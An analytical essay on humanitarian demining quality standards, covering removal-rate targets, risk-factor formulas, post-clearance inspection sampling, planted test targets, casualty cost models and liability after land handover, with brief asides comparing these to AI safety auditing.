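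The calculation is least reliable for the items that a fade-out is meant to catch, because distances cannot be negative and a few stray munitions may land much further out than a normal distribution predicts. Under a normal distribution, five standard deviations would be enough for a one-in-a-million chance that an item lies outside the boundary, so six would leave ample margin. That chance also differs from a person's yearly risk of injury, to which the one-in-a-million rule normally applies. Keeley accepts that the method needs testing against records of real finds and will not work where there are only one or two mines.

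## What did 99.6% measure, and can inspection show that land is clear?

The 99.6% standard set a removal rate, which is not enough to determine how many mines are left. Schoeck (2001), in *The Quantification of Safety and Risk*, thought the standard made no sense for this reason and proposed a measure that does not use the original number of mines.

### Mines removed and mines left

Around each mine is a small patch of ground where a footstep will set it off. Schoeck adds up these patches and divides the total by the area of the field:

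r = a × n ÷ A

Here a is the size of one patch, n is the number of mines left and A is the area. He calls r the risk factor, which is the probability that one step at a random spot sets off a mine.

His example is a field of 100 by 100 metres, about the size of a football pitch, in which deminers have missed ten mines. Each patch measures 0.05 square metres, a circle 25 centimetres across:

r = 0.05 × 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00005

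Schoeck first expressed this as a "safety factor", s = 1 − r, which comes to 99.995%. That figure sounds reassuring, even though nobody would willingly walk across the field. If a second search removes five of the ten mines, the danger falls by half, but the safety factor rises only to 99.9975%. He therefore preferred r, which also falls by half.

The risk factor looks tiny too, because it covers only a single step. Over the roughly 140 steps it takes to walk straight across the field, the risk adds up to about 0.7%.

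A field that meets the 1997 standard can be four times as dangerous as one of the same size that fails it. If a field of this size has 1,000 mines and deminers remove 99.6% of them, four remain and the risk factor is 0.00002. If it has ten mines and they miss one, the removal rate is only 90%, but the risk factor is 0.000005.

If an authority applied the standard field by field, it was also stricter for small minefields than for large ones. In a field with fewer than 250 mines, missing one brings the removal rate below 99.6%, so deminers had to find every mine. At three devices per 1,000 square metres, a field must cover more than 80,000 square metres to hold 250, and most Afghan minefields were less dense than that. The standard therefore allowed missed mines only in very large or very dense minefields, where 0.4% amounted to the most mines.

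Neither the removal rate nor the risk factor accounts for how many people use the land. If deminers removed 80% of the mines and people then entered a field they had avoided, the risk would rise, as Keeley notes, even though r would fall to a fifth of its earlier value.

### Combining imperfect methods

Removal rates are more useful for comparing and combining search methods. The Norwegian defence report *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining* argues that no single tool can clear land well enough. It recommends using several tools in turn on the same ground, each of which finds 80 to 90% of the mines. The tools must be statistically independent, meaning that a mine missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next. Each pass then removes 80 to 90% of the remaining mines, while the total cost is only the sum of the costs of each pass.

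Schoeck gives the formula for three passes:

mines left = n₀ × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃)

where n₀ is the original number of mines and each h is the share that one method finds. If a field has 1,000 mines and each of three methods finds 90%, the calculation is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, which leaves one mine and gives a removal rate of 99.9%. Three methods that each find 80% would leave eight mines, too many for the 1997 standard. A fourth would bring the expected number below two.

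Schoeck did not trust the formula once few mines were left. Suppose a 90% method has found 100 mines, so that about ten remain. The formula predicts that a second 90% method will leave one. He objected that a percentage measured on large numbers of mines does not carry over to ten. If the percentage does apply, one is the correct average, but the second method would leave a field with no mines about 35% of the time, one about 39% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time.

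Whatever hid a mine from the first method may also hide it from the second. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 mines contain so little metal, or lie so deep, that none of the three methods can detect them. Each method can still score 90% in a trial by finding 900 of the other 950. After three passes, almost all of those 950 are gone but the 50 undetectable mines remain, where the formula predicted that only one mine would be left. Further passes with similar tools would not find them.

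Deminers face blind spots of this kind. *Land Release Research Agenda* (Rabie and Basto, 2026) reports that hand-held metal detectors, still the main detection tool, have trouble detecting low-metal devices and working at some required depths. Delegates made similar complaints in 1999. Soils rich in iron or other minerals make the detectors less accurate, and wet clay can reduce the accuracy of ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio waves into the soil and picks up the echoes. If several tools follow the same marked lanes, a marking error can also cause them all to miss the same ground.

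Combining two sensors in one instrument does not necessarily give the benefit that the Norwegian report describes. Rabie and Basto discuss detectors that combine metal detection with radar, mainly to reduce false alarms. These can produce as few as 40 false alarms per mine in coarse, dry soil, but may still produce between 100 and 1,000 in less favourable soil. They can cost ten times as much as an ordinary detector. If the operator uses the radar to dismiss signals from the metal detector, a mine has to register on both sensors before anyone digs. Two independent sensors that each detect 90% of mines would find 81% when used this way, fewer than either alone. The formula works only if deminers investigate every signal from every tool.

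Schoeck, a consultant to a firm that developed demining equipment and cleared farmland in the Balkans, hoped to avoid the problem on farmland by milling all the soil by machine. He believed this would bring the risk to zero without a second method. Under the IMAS, however, machine-processed land counted as cleared only if a second method had followed or the machine had fully excavated the soil.

### What a sample can find

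IMAS 09.20, an early standard in the series, set out how national authorities should inspect land after clearance. It adapted ISO 2859, an international standard for checking batches of factory goods. An inspector takes a random sample from the batch, counts the defective items and rejects the whole batch if there are too many. IMAS 09.20 treated a piece of cleared land, called a lot, as the batch and each square metre as an item.

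The limit was 35 defective square metres in every 10,000, or 0.35%. GICHD's *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (2012) calls this "a fairly strict criterion". It repeats IMAS 09.20's comparison of the limit to a surgeon's risk of catching HIV when a glove breaks during an operation on an infected patient. But that is a risk per accident and the limit is a density of defects on land, so the comparison does little to show whether 0.35% is strict enough. Schoeck's football pitch with ten missed mines has a mine in 0.1% of its square metres, well within the limit. Most Afghan minefields were also within the limit before clearance, which had been Trevelyan's objection to the proposed 0.3%.

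IMAS 09.20 still required full clearance. The limit helped determine how much ground the inspectors had to search, along with the size of the lot, the planned use of the land and the operator's record. New operators faced "tightened" inspection, while those with a consistent record could move to "reduced" inspection or skip it.

IMAS 09.20 gives the example of 8,000 square metres of grazing land that a proven operator has cleared. The inspectors search 444 square metres. If they find nothing, this gives enough confidence under the standard that the entire lot is clear.

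At the limit of 0.35%, this lot would contain 28 defective square metres. If each holds a missed mine and the inspectors detect every mine in the ground they search, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If the lot holds only one missed mine, the chance is 444 ÷ 8,000, or less than 6%. A clean sample is therefore fairly good evidence against 28 missed mines but almost no evidence against one. For land near a school or a well, with tightened inspection, the sample rises to 1,173 square metres, which still gives only about a 15% chance of finding a single missed mine.

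Inspection is somewhat more likely to find a missed mine in a small lot. GICHD reports that under the same rules as for the grazing land, inspectors would search 339 square metres of a 1,350-square-metre lot and find a single missed mine 25% of the time. The sample is nearly as large as for the 8,000-square-metre lot because its size depends mostly on the 0.35% limit and only slightly on lot size.

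When only one mine is left, the chance of finding it cannot exceed the share of the land that inspectors search. To be 90% sure of finding it, they must search at least 90% of the land. Trevelyan calculated in 2000 that showing a density as low as one device per 10,000 square metres would mean inspecting almost the whole minefield, and that the usual inspection of 5 or 10% was not enough.

The 444-square-metre sample could contain no mines even if nobody had cleared the minefield. According to Trevelyan's figures, around half of Afghan minefields originally held less than one device per 1,000 square metres. At one mine per 1,000 square metres, a lot of 8,000 square metres would contain eight mines, and the sample would contain none of them about 63% of the time.

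In practice, inspectors would probably notice the scrap metal. If the rules require metal-free ground, any scrap left behind is a sign that the deminers did not search there. If they skipped 80 of the 8,000 square metres, and each of those contains scrap, a random sample of 444 separate square metres would include some of the skipped ground about 99% of the time. Inspection can therefore be good at revealing unsearched ground even though it is poor at revealing a mine that deminers missed in ground they searched. But two of the six countries in the GICHD review did not require metal-free ground. They required only that deminers had investigated every signal, and rain soon erases the traces of their digging.

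All these probabilities assume that inspectors find every mine in the ground they search. That is doubtful, because inspectors normally use the same procedures and equipment as the deminers did. In its guide to clearing IEDs, GICHD defends this practice as fair and reliable. It is fair to the operator, who cannot be faulted for missing something that the approved equipment could not detect. But as Trevelyan noted, a target missed during clearance may be missed again during inspection. If inspectors in the 1,350-square-metre lot had only an even chance of detecting the missed mine when they searched the right spot, their overall chance of finding it would fall from 25% to about 13%. If their detectors cannot pick up that type of mine, the chance is zero however much ground they search. The statistical tools that McKinstry, Pulsipher and Gilbert (2003) developed for munitions searches account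 for both the ground left out of the sample and the objects missed within it.

ISO 2859 also assumes that a batch is much the same throughout, but mines lie in rows or clusters and some ground is harder to search. Under IMAS 09.20, inspectors still had to choose their squares at random, because using their own judgement could bias the sample. GICHD recommended that inspectors instead concentrate on weak teams and on places where they are more likely to find a missed mine. Inspectors should find more mines this way for the same effort, but the results can't be used as an estimate for the rest of the land.

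### Inspections in six countries

When GICHD did its review, about 14 of the world's roughly 50 active demining programmes inspected finished land. GICHD visited six of them: Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Bosnia, Colombia, Croatia and Jordan. It reported their results under letters instead of names to avoid unfavourable comparisons. None of the six followed IMAS 09.20 exactly. In Country B, inspectors routinely ignored the national version of the standard because it was too complicated.

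Inspectors in five countries searched 7.1 million square metres in 2010, at a cost of $5.9 million, and found about six mines. The underlying figures are less clear-cut than this summary suggests.

| Country | Share of cleared land inspected | Square metres inspected in 2010 | Finds counted for 2010 | What they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At most 5% | 635,000 | 1.1 | Mines, as a yearly average since 2004 |
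| B | About 1% | 500,000 | 2 | Unclear |
| C | 10 to 30% | 2,637,729 | 0 | |
| D | 10%, at problem sites only | No figure | 2 | Large pieces of metal or similar |
| E | 23% | 3,259,400 | 0 | |
| F | Varies | 14,000 | 0.6 | Mines, as a yearly average since 2006 |

The finds add up to 5.7, which GICHD rounds to six. This total includes two finds from Country D that were not mines, even though the land total excludes that country. Without them, there were 3.7 finds on 7.05 million square metres. Country B's two finds are also uncertain. According to the review's text, only a missed explosive counts as a critical failure there, but according to its table, nobody knows whether the finds were explosives or pieces of metal. If they were metal, only 1.7 finds remain. Both figures are averages over several years.

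The estimated cost of inspection is probably too low. GICHD assumed a price of $0.82 per square metre, which it describes as comparatively low. Countries A, B and F supplied their own estimates, which work out at about $1.70 to $4.10. Using those figures where they exist and $0.82 elsewhere brings the total to about $7 million, or $1.9 million for each of the 3.7 finds, compared with about $1 million per find using the uncorrected figures. The corrections therefore strengthen GICHD's case that inspection is an expensive way to find missed mines. Inspection also added five to ten days or more to many tasks.

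GICHD concluded from the small number of finds that cleared land is typically of very high quality, which is fairly well supported as a claim about the average. The corrected figures amount to one find per 1.9 million square metres. Even if inspectors had overlooked nine out of ten mines in the ground they searched, the density would have been about one mine per 190,000 square metres, lower than the strictest limit Trevelyan thought acceptable for Afghanistan. Inspection can show that a programme does good work if it covers millions of square metres, but a few hundred are not enough to show that one field is clear. Inspecting more land also does not help if the inspectors' detectors never pick up a particular type of mine.

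The average also combines countries with different rates. Country F had one find per 23,000 square metres inspected, though this compares a yearly average with the land inspected in a single year. Its inspectors spent 80% of their time where deminers had found mines, but the three missed mines they discovered were all outside the mine rows. Machines and dogs work on quite different principles, yet both had processed that ground and left mines behind, in places where inspectors doing a targeted inspection would have been less likely to look.

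### Mines that turned up after handover

Mines found on land that an authority has accepted also provide evidence. In Country A, people found 58 missed mines and other munitions on handed-over land between 1998 and 2010, and inspectors had found eight mines since 2004. In Country B, according to unofficial reports in 2010, 83 items had been missed on handed-over land. Inspectors there had found two that year and five the year before. Country C reported none.

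GICHD's view of average quality could still be right, because the review does not say how much land the countries had handed over. Over tens of millions of square metres, 83 items would still be a low density. But many missed items got past inspection, as one would expect from Country B's sample of 1%. If its two finds in 2010 were explosives and the sample was representative, that year's land held about 200 missed items, of which the inspectors removed two. The true number was probably lower, since the inspectors partly targeted riskier places and also searched ground that surveyors had released without clearing it.

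Officials in all six countries wanted to keep some form of inspection anyway. They valued its effect on operators, who take more care if they expect a check and may have to pay to clear the land again. Some authorities thought this effect especially important for commercial companies competing for contracts. In Country A, however, the operator inspected its own work under the supervision of government monitors, which weakens the incentive to take care. Officials in the six countries rarely claimed that inspection made them more confident that the land was clear.

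There is little evidence on whether the deterrent works. Most programmes operated without inspection, and GICHD reports a general impression in the sector that the land they cleared was no worse. It also acknowledges that very few official statistics existed on accidents on cleared land, so nobody could check that impression.

Preference Consulting, a Swedish company that analysed the sampling rules for the review, concluded that the best plan under those rules was "not to perform sampling at all", because confidence in the land was already so high, notably in Bosnia, that sampling could hardly raise it. Gilbert and Larsson (2013) presented the review in a journal article, *A Review of External Post-clearance Inspection*. Ekenberg, Fasth and Larsson (2018), in *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining*, also found that sampling adds little confidence and that programmes could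 save substantial sums. They recommend weighing the cost of sampling against the benefit of spending the same money on clearing new land. Larsson is an author of both papers, so they are not independent evidence.

The economic argument is good when an operator has a long record of clean inspections. But that record is part of the reason for the high confidence, and it stops growing when inspection stops. A programme that stopped sampling entirely would also be less likely to notice if an operator's work got worse. GICHD also suggested inspecting good operators occasionally and poor ones frequently, which avoids much of this problem.

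### What replaced IMAS 09.20

GICHD wanted IMAS 09.20 completely revised and made part of a broader standard. UNMAS's *Quality Management in Mine Action* (IMAS 07.12, 2016) took over much of its role. The new standard covers survey as well as clearance, and leaves the inspection of finished land to a companion standard on monitoring, IMAS 07.40. UNMAS now maintains that managing quality "is not a complex or technical challenge", and the new standard sets no percentage of land to inspect. The amount of checking depends on how important the work is for safety and how well the operator's own quality system functions.

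The 2016 standard is based on the idea that confidence in a product requires confidence in what went into it and how it was made. Lauritzen and Larsen had argued much the same in 1997. For demining, this means checking deminers' competence, testing detectors before, during and after use, and being able to trace each team and detector to the sites where they worked. UNMAS suggests monitoring land after handover with data from national health systems, which could eventually supply the accident figures that the 2012 review lacked.

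Some countries still inspect finished land. CMAA (2019) adopted the new approach in Cambodia, including checks before land is released. Lebanon's national mine action centre, LMAC, still has inspectors examine finished land before its owners get it back. *Annex B to Article 4 Extension Request SWP 02.02* (2020), a national procedure filed under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, also keeps sampling as part of quality management.

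### Planting targets for deminers to find

Sampling fails mainly because missed mines are so rare. Trevelyan's solution was to have inspectors plant harmless targets in greater numbers. They would place these at random positions before or during clearance, without telling the deminers where or how many. The share that the deminers recover estimates how well they search. Inspectors can calculate this share without knowing how many mines the field contained, because they know how many targets they planted. Researchers similarly plant harmful behaviours in AI models to test auditors.

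Trevelyan proposed two kinds of target. Shallow ones that any working detector would pick up show whether deminers have skipped any ground. Deeper ones show how far down the detectors work, and he thought 40 to 50 of these would be enough.

The shallow targets could be small pieces of metal, each stamped with a number and coated in plastic the colour of the ground. Every day or two, someone standing in a cleared lane throws a few onto the ground that deminers will search next, as far as five to seven metres away, so nobody has to enter the minefield to place them. When deminers find one, they put it in the pocket of a small flag and leave the flag there so that the team leader can record the position. To place deeper targets in uncleared ground, Trevelyan's team began designing a remotely triggered tool similar to a nail gun.

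Trevelyan wrote that if deminers find all of 200 randomly placed targets, one can be 90% sure that they have covered 99% of the area. The correct figure is slightly lower. If they had covered exactly 99%, each target would have a 99% chance of lying in ground they had searched. The chance that all 200 did so would be

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so finding all 200 gives about 87% confidence that coverage is at least 99%. For 90% confidence, deminers would have to find 230 targets out of 230. If they missed just one of those, the confidence would drop to about 67%.

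The same arithmetic shows how hard it would have been to verify the 99.6% standard. Schoeck had asked which method could measure a removal rate to within one part in a thousand. To show with 90% confidence that the rate is at least 99.6%, a team would have to find every one of 575 planted targets. One team might do that over a whole season, but 575 targets is a lot for one field.

Planted targets can also help estimate how many mines are left. If a team has found 100 mines and, judging by the targets, finds 99% of what is there, the field originally held about 101 mines and about one remains. If the team had found only ten mines at the same rate, the expected number left would be about 0.1. This expected number is the n in Schoeck's formula, and calculating it requires a count of mines as well as a removal rate.

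The estimate is only valid for mines that are as easy to find as the targets. A team could recover every metal tag and still miss every mine with almost no metal in it. The person choosing the targets has to know which mines the detectors tend to miss and plant objects that imitate them, at realistic depths. The deminers must not be able to recognise the targets or guess where they are. Trevelyan wanted controlled field trials with several demining organisations to settle such problems. He also expected the method to improve the deminers' work, because they would hear about a missed target soon afterwards, while an ordinary inspection might come weeks or months later.

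## Does a stricter clearance standard prevent more casualties?

A programme with a fixed budget can search one field until almost no mines are left, or search several fields less thoroughly. The strongest argument against full clearance is that people keep getting hurt in untouched fields while deminers look for the last mines in the current one. That argument depends on the mines already being in the ground. Whether AI has a comparable existing hazard is a separate question.

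GICHD's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management of Mined Areas* (2005) describes a site in Cambodia of about 500 by 700 metres. In six months, 35 deminers cleared 40% of it and found thirty mines, all in one straight line. Local information suggested that there were no other mines, but the team expected to spend nine more months clearing the rest of the site, and none of the managers had considered stopping.

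Hess's *Paved with Good Intentions* describes a similar case from Vietnam. Developers planned to cover a 27-hectare site with at least 1.4 metres of soil and not dig there afterwards. Hess calculated that nothing smaller than a 155-millimetre artillery shell could then break the surface. A search for items of that size would have taken 45 to 60 days. National policy required clearing items of every size to a depth of five metres, which took eight months.

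Such waste is still common. Rabie and Basto report that programmes without reliable data often fall back on full clearance, sometimes of safe land, and Mine Action Review (2026) urges Cambodia to stop sending teams to land with no evidence of mines. But a tolerance for missed mines would not have saved time at either site. The Cambodian team was searching ground that probably held no mines, and the Vietnamese rule required searching deeper than necessary. An authority can correct both mistakes and still require full clearance, because the authority specifies the area and depth to be cleared. An argument for a tolerance needs an example where thoroughness itself slows the work.

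### The Battambang model

An annex to GICHD's 2005 study contains such an example, which GICHD calls illustrative. Battambang, a province in western Cambodia, had 186 mine victims in 2002, and the model assumes that it had 1,500 square kilometres of mined land. Manual teams clear 14 square kilometres a year and remove 99.6% of the mines. Machines clear three times as much land at half the cost but remove only 95%. GICHD added up the casualties over 40 years for three rates of population growth. The costs in brackets include the clearance programme and $1 million for each casualty.

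| Programme | 3% growth | 4% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance | 14,025 ($14.0bn) | 17,675 ($17.7bn) | 22,469 ($22.5bn) |
| Manual, 99.6% | 10,850 ($16.8bn) | 13,481 ($19.4bn) | 16,908 ($22.8bn) |
| Machine, 95% | 5,114 ($8.1bn) | 5,925 ($8.9bn) | 6,917 ($9.9bn) |

Machines stay ahead in the long run even if they remove only 80% of the mines. A short formula reproduces the casualty totals for 3% growth:

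casualties in year t = 186 × 1.03ᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − h × s)

Here h is the removal rate and s is the share of mined land the programme has treated by the end of year t.

The machines' whole advantage comes from their speed. If manual teams could work as fast as the machines and still remove 99.6% of the mines, the formula gives 4,683 casualties. Tripling the speed prevents 6,167 casualties, while lowering the removal rate to 95% adds 431. At their higher speed, the machines would need to remove only about 34% of the mines to match the manual total. The model therefore supports accepting more missed mines only if doing so makes the work faster.

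There is little evidence for that exchange. GICHD took its figures from Brown (1999), in *Mine Action*, who called the underlying example "a fictitious case". Some mechanical projects claimed to work six to ten times as fast as manual teams. Brown assumed they were three times as fast, to allow for repeated passes and checks by dogs or deminers, and chose 95% as a nominal removal rate. Brown also complained that the UN's 99.6% and the usual estimates of 75 to 90% for machines were equally "plucked from the air". The model's manual figure is doubtful too. GICHD cites a trial in which experienced deminers with metal detectors found only 90% of the mines under ideal conditions, although the full manual process, which includes digging, appeared to do better.

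The cost figures also have problems. Brown assumed that machines halve the cost per square kilometre. GICHD halves the yearly cost while tripling the area cleared each year, which reduces the cost per square kilometre to one-sixth of the manual cost. The table also implies that the manual programme costs about $5.9 billion over 40 years, but at the annex's price of $1 million per square kilometre, clearing 560 square kilometres would cost $0.56 billion. Using that figure lowers the total for manual clearance to $11.4 billion. This is less than the cost of doing nothing, contrary to GICHD's remark that doing nothing could be cheaper than slow manual clearance.

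The price of $1 million per casualty does not affect the ranking of machines and manual teams, because machines do better on both casualties and programme cost. It does affect whether clearance is worth paying for. The manual programme costs $0.56 billion, or about $176,000 for each casualty it prevents. *Applying the FAIR Model to Quantify Residual Risk in Humanitarian Land Release* (Valentine and Hartung, 2025) cites a survey that valued preventing one death among rural Cambodians at about $400,000. Earlier analyses counted only lost income and arrived at a few thousand dollars. Manual clearance looks worthwhile at the survey's value and far too expensive at the earlier one. However, $400,000 is probably too high a value per casualty, because many casualties survive.

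### Where people get hurt

The model spreads the danger evenly over the mined land, so clearing any square kilometre prevents the same number of casualties. Real programmes can start with the most dangerous land. Suppose half the casualties came from a tenth of the land and both programmes began there. The manual total would fall from 10,850 to about 6,500, and the machine total from 5,114 to about 3,300. The machine total would still be lower, but the reduction in the manual total would be about ten times the difference in casualties between the 99.6% and 95% standards at machine speed.

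GICHD also assumes that nobody learns to avoid mines, awareness programmes don't change what people do, and mines never deteriorate. Casualties therefore grow with the population. Manual teams treat less than 1% of the mined land each year while the population grows by 3%, so yearly casualties keep rising.

Casualties fell instead. For 2025, the model predicts about 285 casualties in Battambang with manual clearance and 133 with machines. The province had 13, and five the year before, according to CMAA's *Monthly Report on Explosive Ordnance Accidents for December 2025*. Clearance alone cannot explain such a fall. Casualties across Cambodia dropped from 875 in 2005 to 450 in 2006, faster than any clearance programme could achieve, and Landmine Monitor (2007) attributed the drop to better economic opportunities and more community involvement in mine action.

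Clearance also sped up. Cambodia cleared 61 square kilometres of mined land in 2024, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025), slightly more than the 60 that GICHD had assumed machines could clear nationally. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) describes Cambodia's rules at the time as broadly in line with the IMAS, so the country reached this speed without officially accepting a 95% standard. Worldwide, survey now contributes more to land release than faster searching does. Landmine Monitor (2025) attributes 80% of the land that treaty members released in 2024 to non-technical survey.

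### When people return to the land

In the model, a missed mine is as dangerous after clearance as before. Trevelyan pointed out that people return once they have confidence in the land, and that the population then grows rapidly. A missed mine may therefore be more dangerous after clearance, when people can grow food on land that warning signs used to keep them off.

By the same formula, machines that clear 95% of mines would lose their advantage if each missed mine became about 14 times as dangerous once people returned. Machines that clear 80% leave four times as many mines, and would lose it if each became about 3.3 times as dangerous.

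Whether those factors are realistic depends on how people used the land before clearance. If villagers already grazed cattle there, clearance might double the number of visits, and fast machine clearance would still prevent more casualties. If someone used to enter once a month and a family now works there every day, the number of visits rises thirtyfold and the slower programme prevents more casualties. Keeley's warning about partly cleared land applies to the second case.

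In *A Risk Strategy for Mine Action*, a consultant's report for the British development ministry, Williams (2003) considers people who have no choice but to use mined land. For them, removing more mines should reduce casualties, even if some mines remain. Williams adds that staying away has its own dangers, such as hunger or life in a refugee camp. Partial clearance is therefore easiest to defend where people already take the risk, and hardest to defend where a warning sign keeps them out. But an authority would need a separate label for partly cleared land, and Williams found that Bosnia's policy had only two categories, suspected land and land with "no visible risk".

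Cambodia's accident records do not show how dangerous released land is, because CMAA classifies accident sites by type, such as crop field, foraging area or village, without recording whether anyone had cleared them. Of the 88 casualties in 2024 and 2025, 47 involved munitions other than mines, and 26 of those 47 occurred in villages or towns. *The number of landmine victims dropped by 26%* (2025), from Cambodia's state demining operator CMAC, reports that about half of accidents happened outside the surveyed hazardous areas. Some of those may have happened on released land, but a stricter standard inside known minefields would not prevent accidents on land that nobody had listed as dangerous.

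Nobody seems to have published a comparison of accident rates on released and unreleased land, or measured the cost per casualty avoided under different standards. GICHD's *Quantifying residual risk in land release* (2025), the brief for an innovation prize, describes current assessments of residual risk as "mostly qualitative and subjective". Valentine and Hartung's entry for the prize multiplies the expected number of encounters with missed explosives by the chance of an explosion and the resulting loss. In their example, a risk of 0.001 deaths a year at $400,000 per death comes to $400 a year, which an authority can compare with the price of more clearance. The method requires an estimate of how many explosives remain and how often people come across them.

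### What each land user is owed

Adding up casualties ignores who suffers them. GICHD's 2005 study lists three criteria that safety regulators use. Under the equity criterion, every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The utility criterion compares the extra benefit of a safety measure with its cost. The technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. In GICHD's view, demining organisations neglect the first two criteria and rely on the technology criterion, trusting manual clearance because people do it. The Battambang model applies only the utility criterion.

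Equity is a serious objection to a 95% standard in a dense minefield. If a field of 100 by 100 metres holds 250 mines, removing 95% leaves 12 or 13. At a risk of about one in a thousand per mine for each crossing, someone who took a different line every day would have an even chance of stepping on a mine within two months. A lower casualty total for the province does not justify that risk to the family that farms the field. In a field with a single mine, the same standard leaves a 5% chance that the mine is still there, and a risk of about one in 20,000 per crossing. To guarantee a minimum of protection, a standard therefore has to limit the risk to the land user instead of setting a removal rate.

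People beside uncleared minefields have the same right to protection. After 40 years, the manual programme in the model has treated 560 of the 1,500 square kilometres, while the machines have treated all of it, so equity does not automatically favour the more thorough method. A mine on released land is worse because an authority has told people they can stop being careful. Brown proposes teaching mine awareness after clearance as well as before it. That would reduce the danger, but it could also keep people off the land. London Business School's *Tackling landmines globally* notes that land stays out of use unless people are certain it is safe.

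### As low as reasonably practicable

One rule in industrial safety combines a minimum level of protection with a comparison of costs. Keeley explains that even when the minimum is met and the risk is tolerable, the risk must still be made as low as reasonably practicable, until it is so small that no further precaution is necessary.

Williams divides risks into three bands. The authority must reject any clearance method that leaves an always intolerable risk, however cheap the method is, because the land would remain unusable. If two methods leave a negligible risk, the authority can choose between them on cost or speed. For risks between these limits, it must decide whether a further reduction justifies the extra resources.

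The answer can depend on whether casualties in other fields are counted. Suppose a second search of a field costs $10,000 and would prevent 0.04 casualties over the years, or $250,000 per casualty. If it considers only that field, an authority that values preventing a casualty at $400,000 should order the search. But if the same money would prevent 0.2 casualties in an untouched field, at $50,000 each, spending it on the second search will leave more people hurt. Williams allows for this, accepting that a safer method may not be justified when it uses far more of a limited supply of resources.

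However, Williams would keep the standard for manual clearance because, as Smith also argued, a thorough search protects the deminers themselves. The savings would have to come from machines or from leaving part of an area unsearched.

### Writing a lower standard into a contract

GICHD wanted the sector to consider "less than perfect" clearance but warned that unscrupulous operators could exploit a contract with a lower standard. A company that had agreed to remove 95% of the mines could save money by removing only 80%, and the finished field would look the same. GICHD therefore wanted to keep the full requirement for any land described as cleared, and proposed "released land" as a separate category.

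A 95% standard would at least be easier to check than the 99.6% standard. With Trevelyan's planted targets, deminers would have to find 45 out of 45, instead of 575 out of 575, to show with 90% confidence that they meet the standard. But a contractor who finds 97% of mines on average would miss at least one of the 45 targets about three times in four. To avoid failing contractors who meet the standard, the authority would have to plant many more targets and allow a few misses.

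## Who is liable for a missed mine?

A contract can specify how thoroughly an operator must search without settling who compensates a farmer who later steps on a mine. GICHD points out in *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions oblige states to clear their land but do not deal with liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm. Liability depends on national law, national mine action standards and the contract, and it usually shifts from the operator to the state when the state accepts the land.

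### While the deminers are working

The operator is responsible for the site during the work. In Cambodia, according to GICHD's *A Guide to Liability and Insurance in Mine Action* (2011), this responsibility lasts from the start of clearance until the national authority declares the land cleared. Under ordinary law, a passer-by hurt during demining can generally sue a careless operator, and some legal systems do not require proof of carelessness if the activity is dangerous. In common law systems, which follow the English tradition, whoever controls a piece of land also has duties towards visitors. English courts have treated construction companies as the occupiers of their building sites, and a court might treat a demining operator the same way.

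Operators usually buy two kinds of insurance for this stage. Personal accident cover pays an injured deminer an agreed sum, whoever was at fault. Third-party liability cover pays outsiders if the operator's negligence injured them or damaged their property.

GICHD quotes a broker's 2010 estimate that insuring one deminer costs $5,000 to $8,000 a year. This covers accidents to deminers, so it does not show the cost of insuring against missed mines. The estimate probably refers to international staff, whose policies typically pay $450,000 to $500,000 for death or permanent disablement. Afghanistan required a minimum payout of only $20,000 for its own deminers, and few operators would pay a quarter of that in premiums every year.

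### What changes at handover

UNMAS regards explosives in the ground as "primarily and ultimately a national responsibility" and holds that the state should accept liability for victims in all affected areas, including land the state has accepted as cleared. Under the IMAS on handover documents, the operator should generally carry no residual risk after formal acceptance. A commercial contract can still leave some of that risk with the operator, who has to decide whether to sign.

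If a mine turns up on cleared land, investigators have to find out whether the operator missed it through carelessness or whether something else explains it, such as a landslide that moved it. Afghan investigators also check whether somebody laid it after the clearance.

Under the IMAS, finding a mine does not in itself make the operator liable. An operator who properly followed the agreed land release policy, and so made all reasonable effort, should not be liable even if somebody is hurt. UNMAS lists four situations in which the operator should be:

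- its wilful misconduct, gross negligence or recklessness caused the accident
- it did not have the necessary accreditation
- it wilfully broke national policy or standards
- it made gross procedural errors or grossly departed from the agreed method.

This leaves liability for ordinary carelessness unclear. Suppose a tired deminer skips half a metre of a lane and misses a mine. The operator has not followed the procedure properly, so the exemption does not clearly apply, but one lapse may not be gross negligence either. A court could still hold the operator liable, because the IMAS do not override national law. According to GICHD, a court in a common law country would ask whether a careful and competent operator would have worked differently and so prevented the injury.

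The wording of the contract can also decide a case. French law distinguishes between a duty to take care and a duty to achieve a result. The claimant has to prove negligence if the operator promised only care, but if it promised a result, the claimant only has to show that it did not deliver it. A promise to remove every mine down to 13 centimetres sounds like a duty to achieve a result, while a promise to make all reasonable effort sounds like a duty to take care. An operator that missed a mine at 10 centimetres because the approved detector could not pick it up would have broken the first promise but perhaps not the second.

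National rules vary more than the IMAS position suggests. The table draws on both GICHD publications. The rules date from 2002 to 2020, and some may have changed since.

| Country | Who is liable after handover | What the operator may still face |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | The government | No further liability |
| Cambodia | The government, if the work had external quality assurance | Claims after misconduct or gross errors |
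| Croatia | The state and its mine action centre, without proof of fault | A demand to repay the state if an investigation blames the operator |
| Lebanon | The operator, but only if an investigation finds misconduct or a breach of the land release process | Further clearance if an item turns up within three months |
| Laos | For the courts to decide | Further clearance if an investigation finds that the work fell short |
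| Mozambique | Not the national authority | Claims under national law or the contract |
| Afghanistan | No law on the matter in early 2011 | Further clearance, payment for damage, and customary compensation to the victim's family |

### Why the transfer often fails to settle the matter

An authority that becomes liable by signing for cleared land has a reason not to sign. GICHD warns that fear of claims or criminal charges could make authorities hesitate to accept land, though it gives no figures on how often this happens. A delay keeps families off land that may be safe, or leaves them using it without a certificate. It also keeps the operator responsible for a site where its deminers have finished work. In 2011, Cambodia's authority was still reviewing its requirements for formal handover, the point at which liability was supposed to pass to the government.

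Some states have no law that makes the transfer effective. Afghanistan drafted mine action legislation in 2006 but had not adopted it by January 2011. When somebody found a missed mine, the authorities relied on custom to decide what the operator owed. In Laos, the regulator can order an operator to clear land again but cannot award compensation. A victim has to go to court for that, which may be unrealistic for a subsistence farmer.

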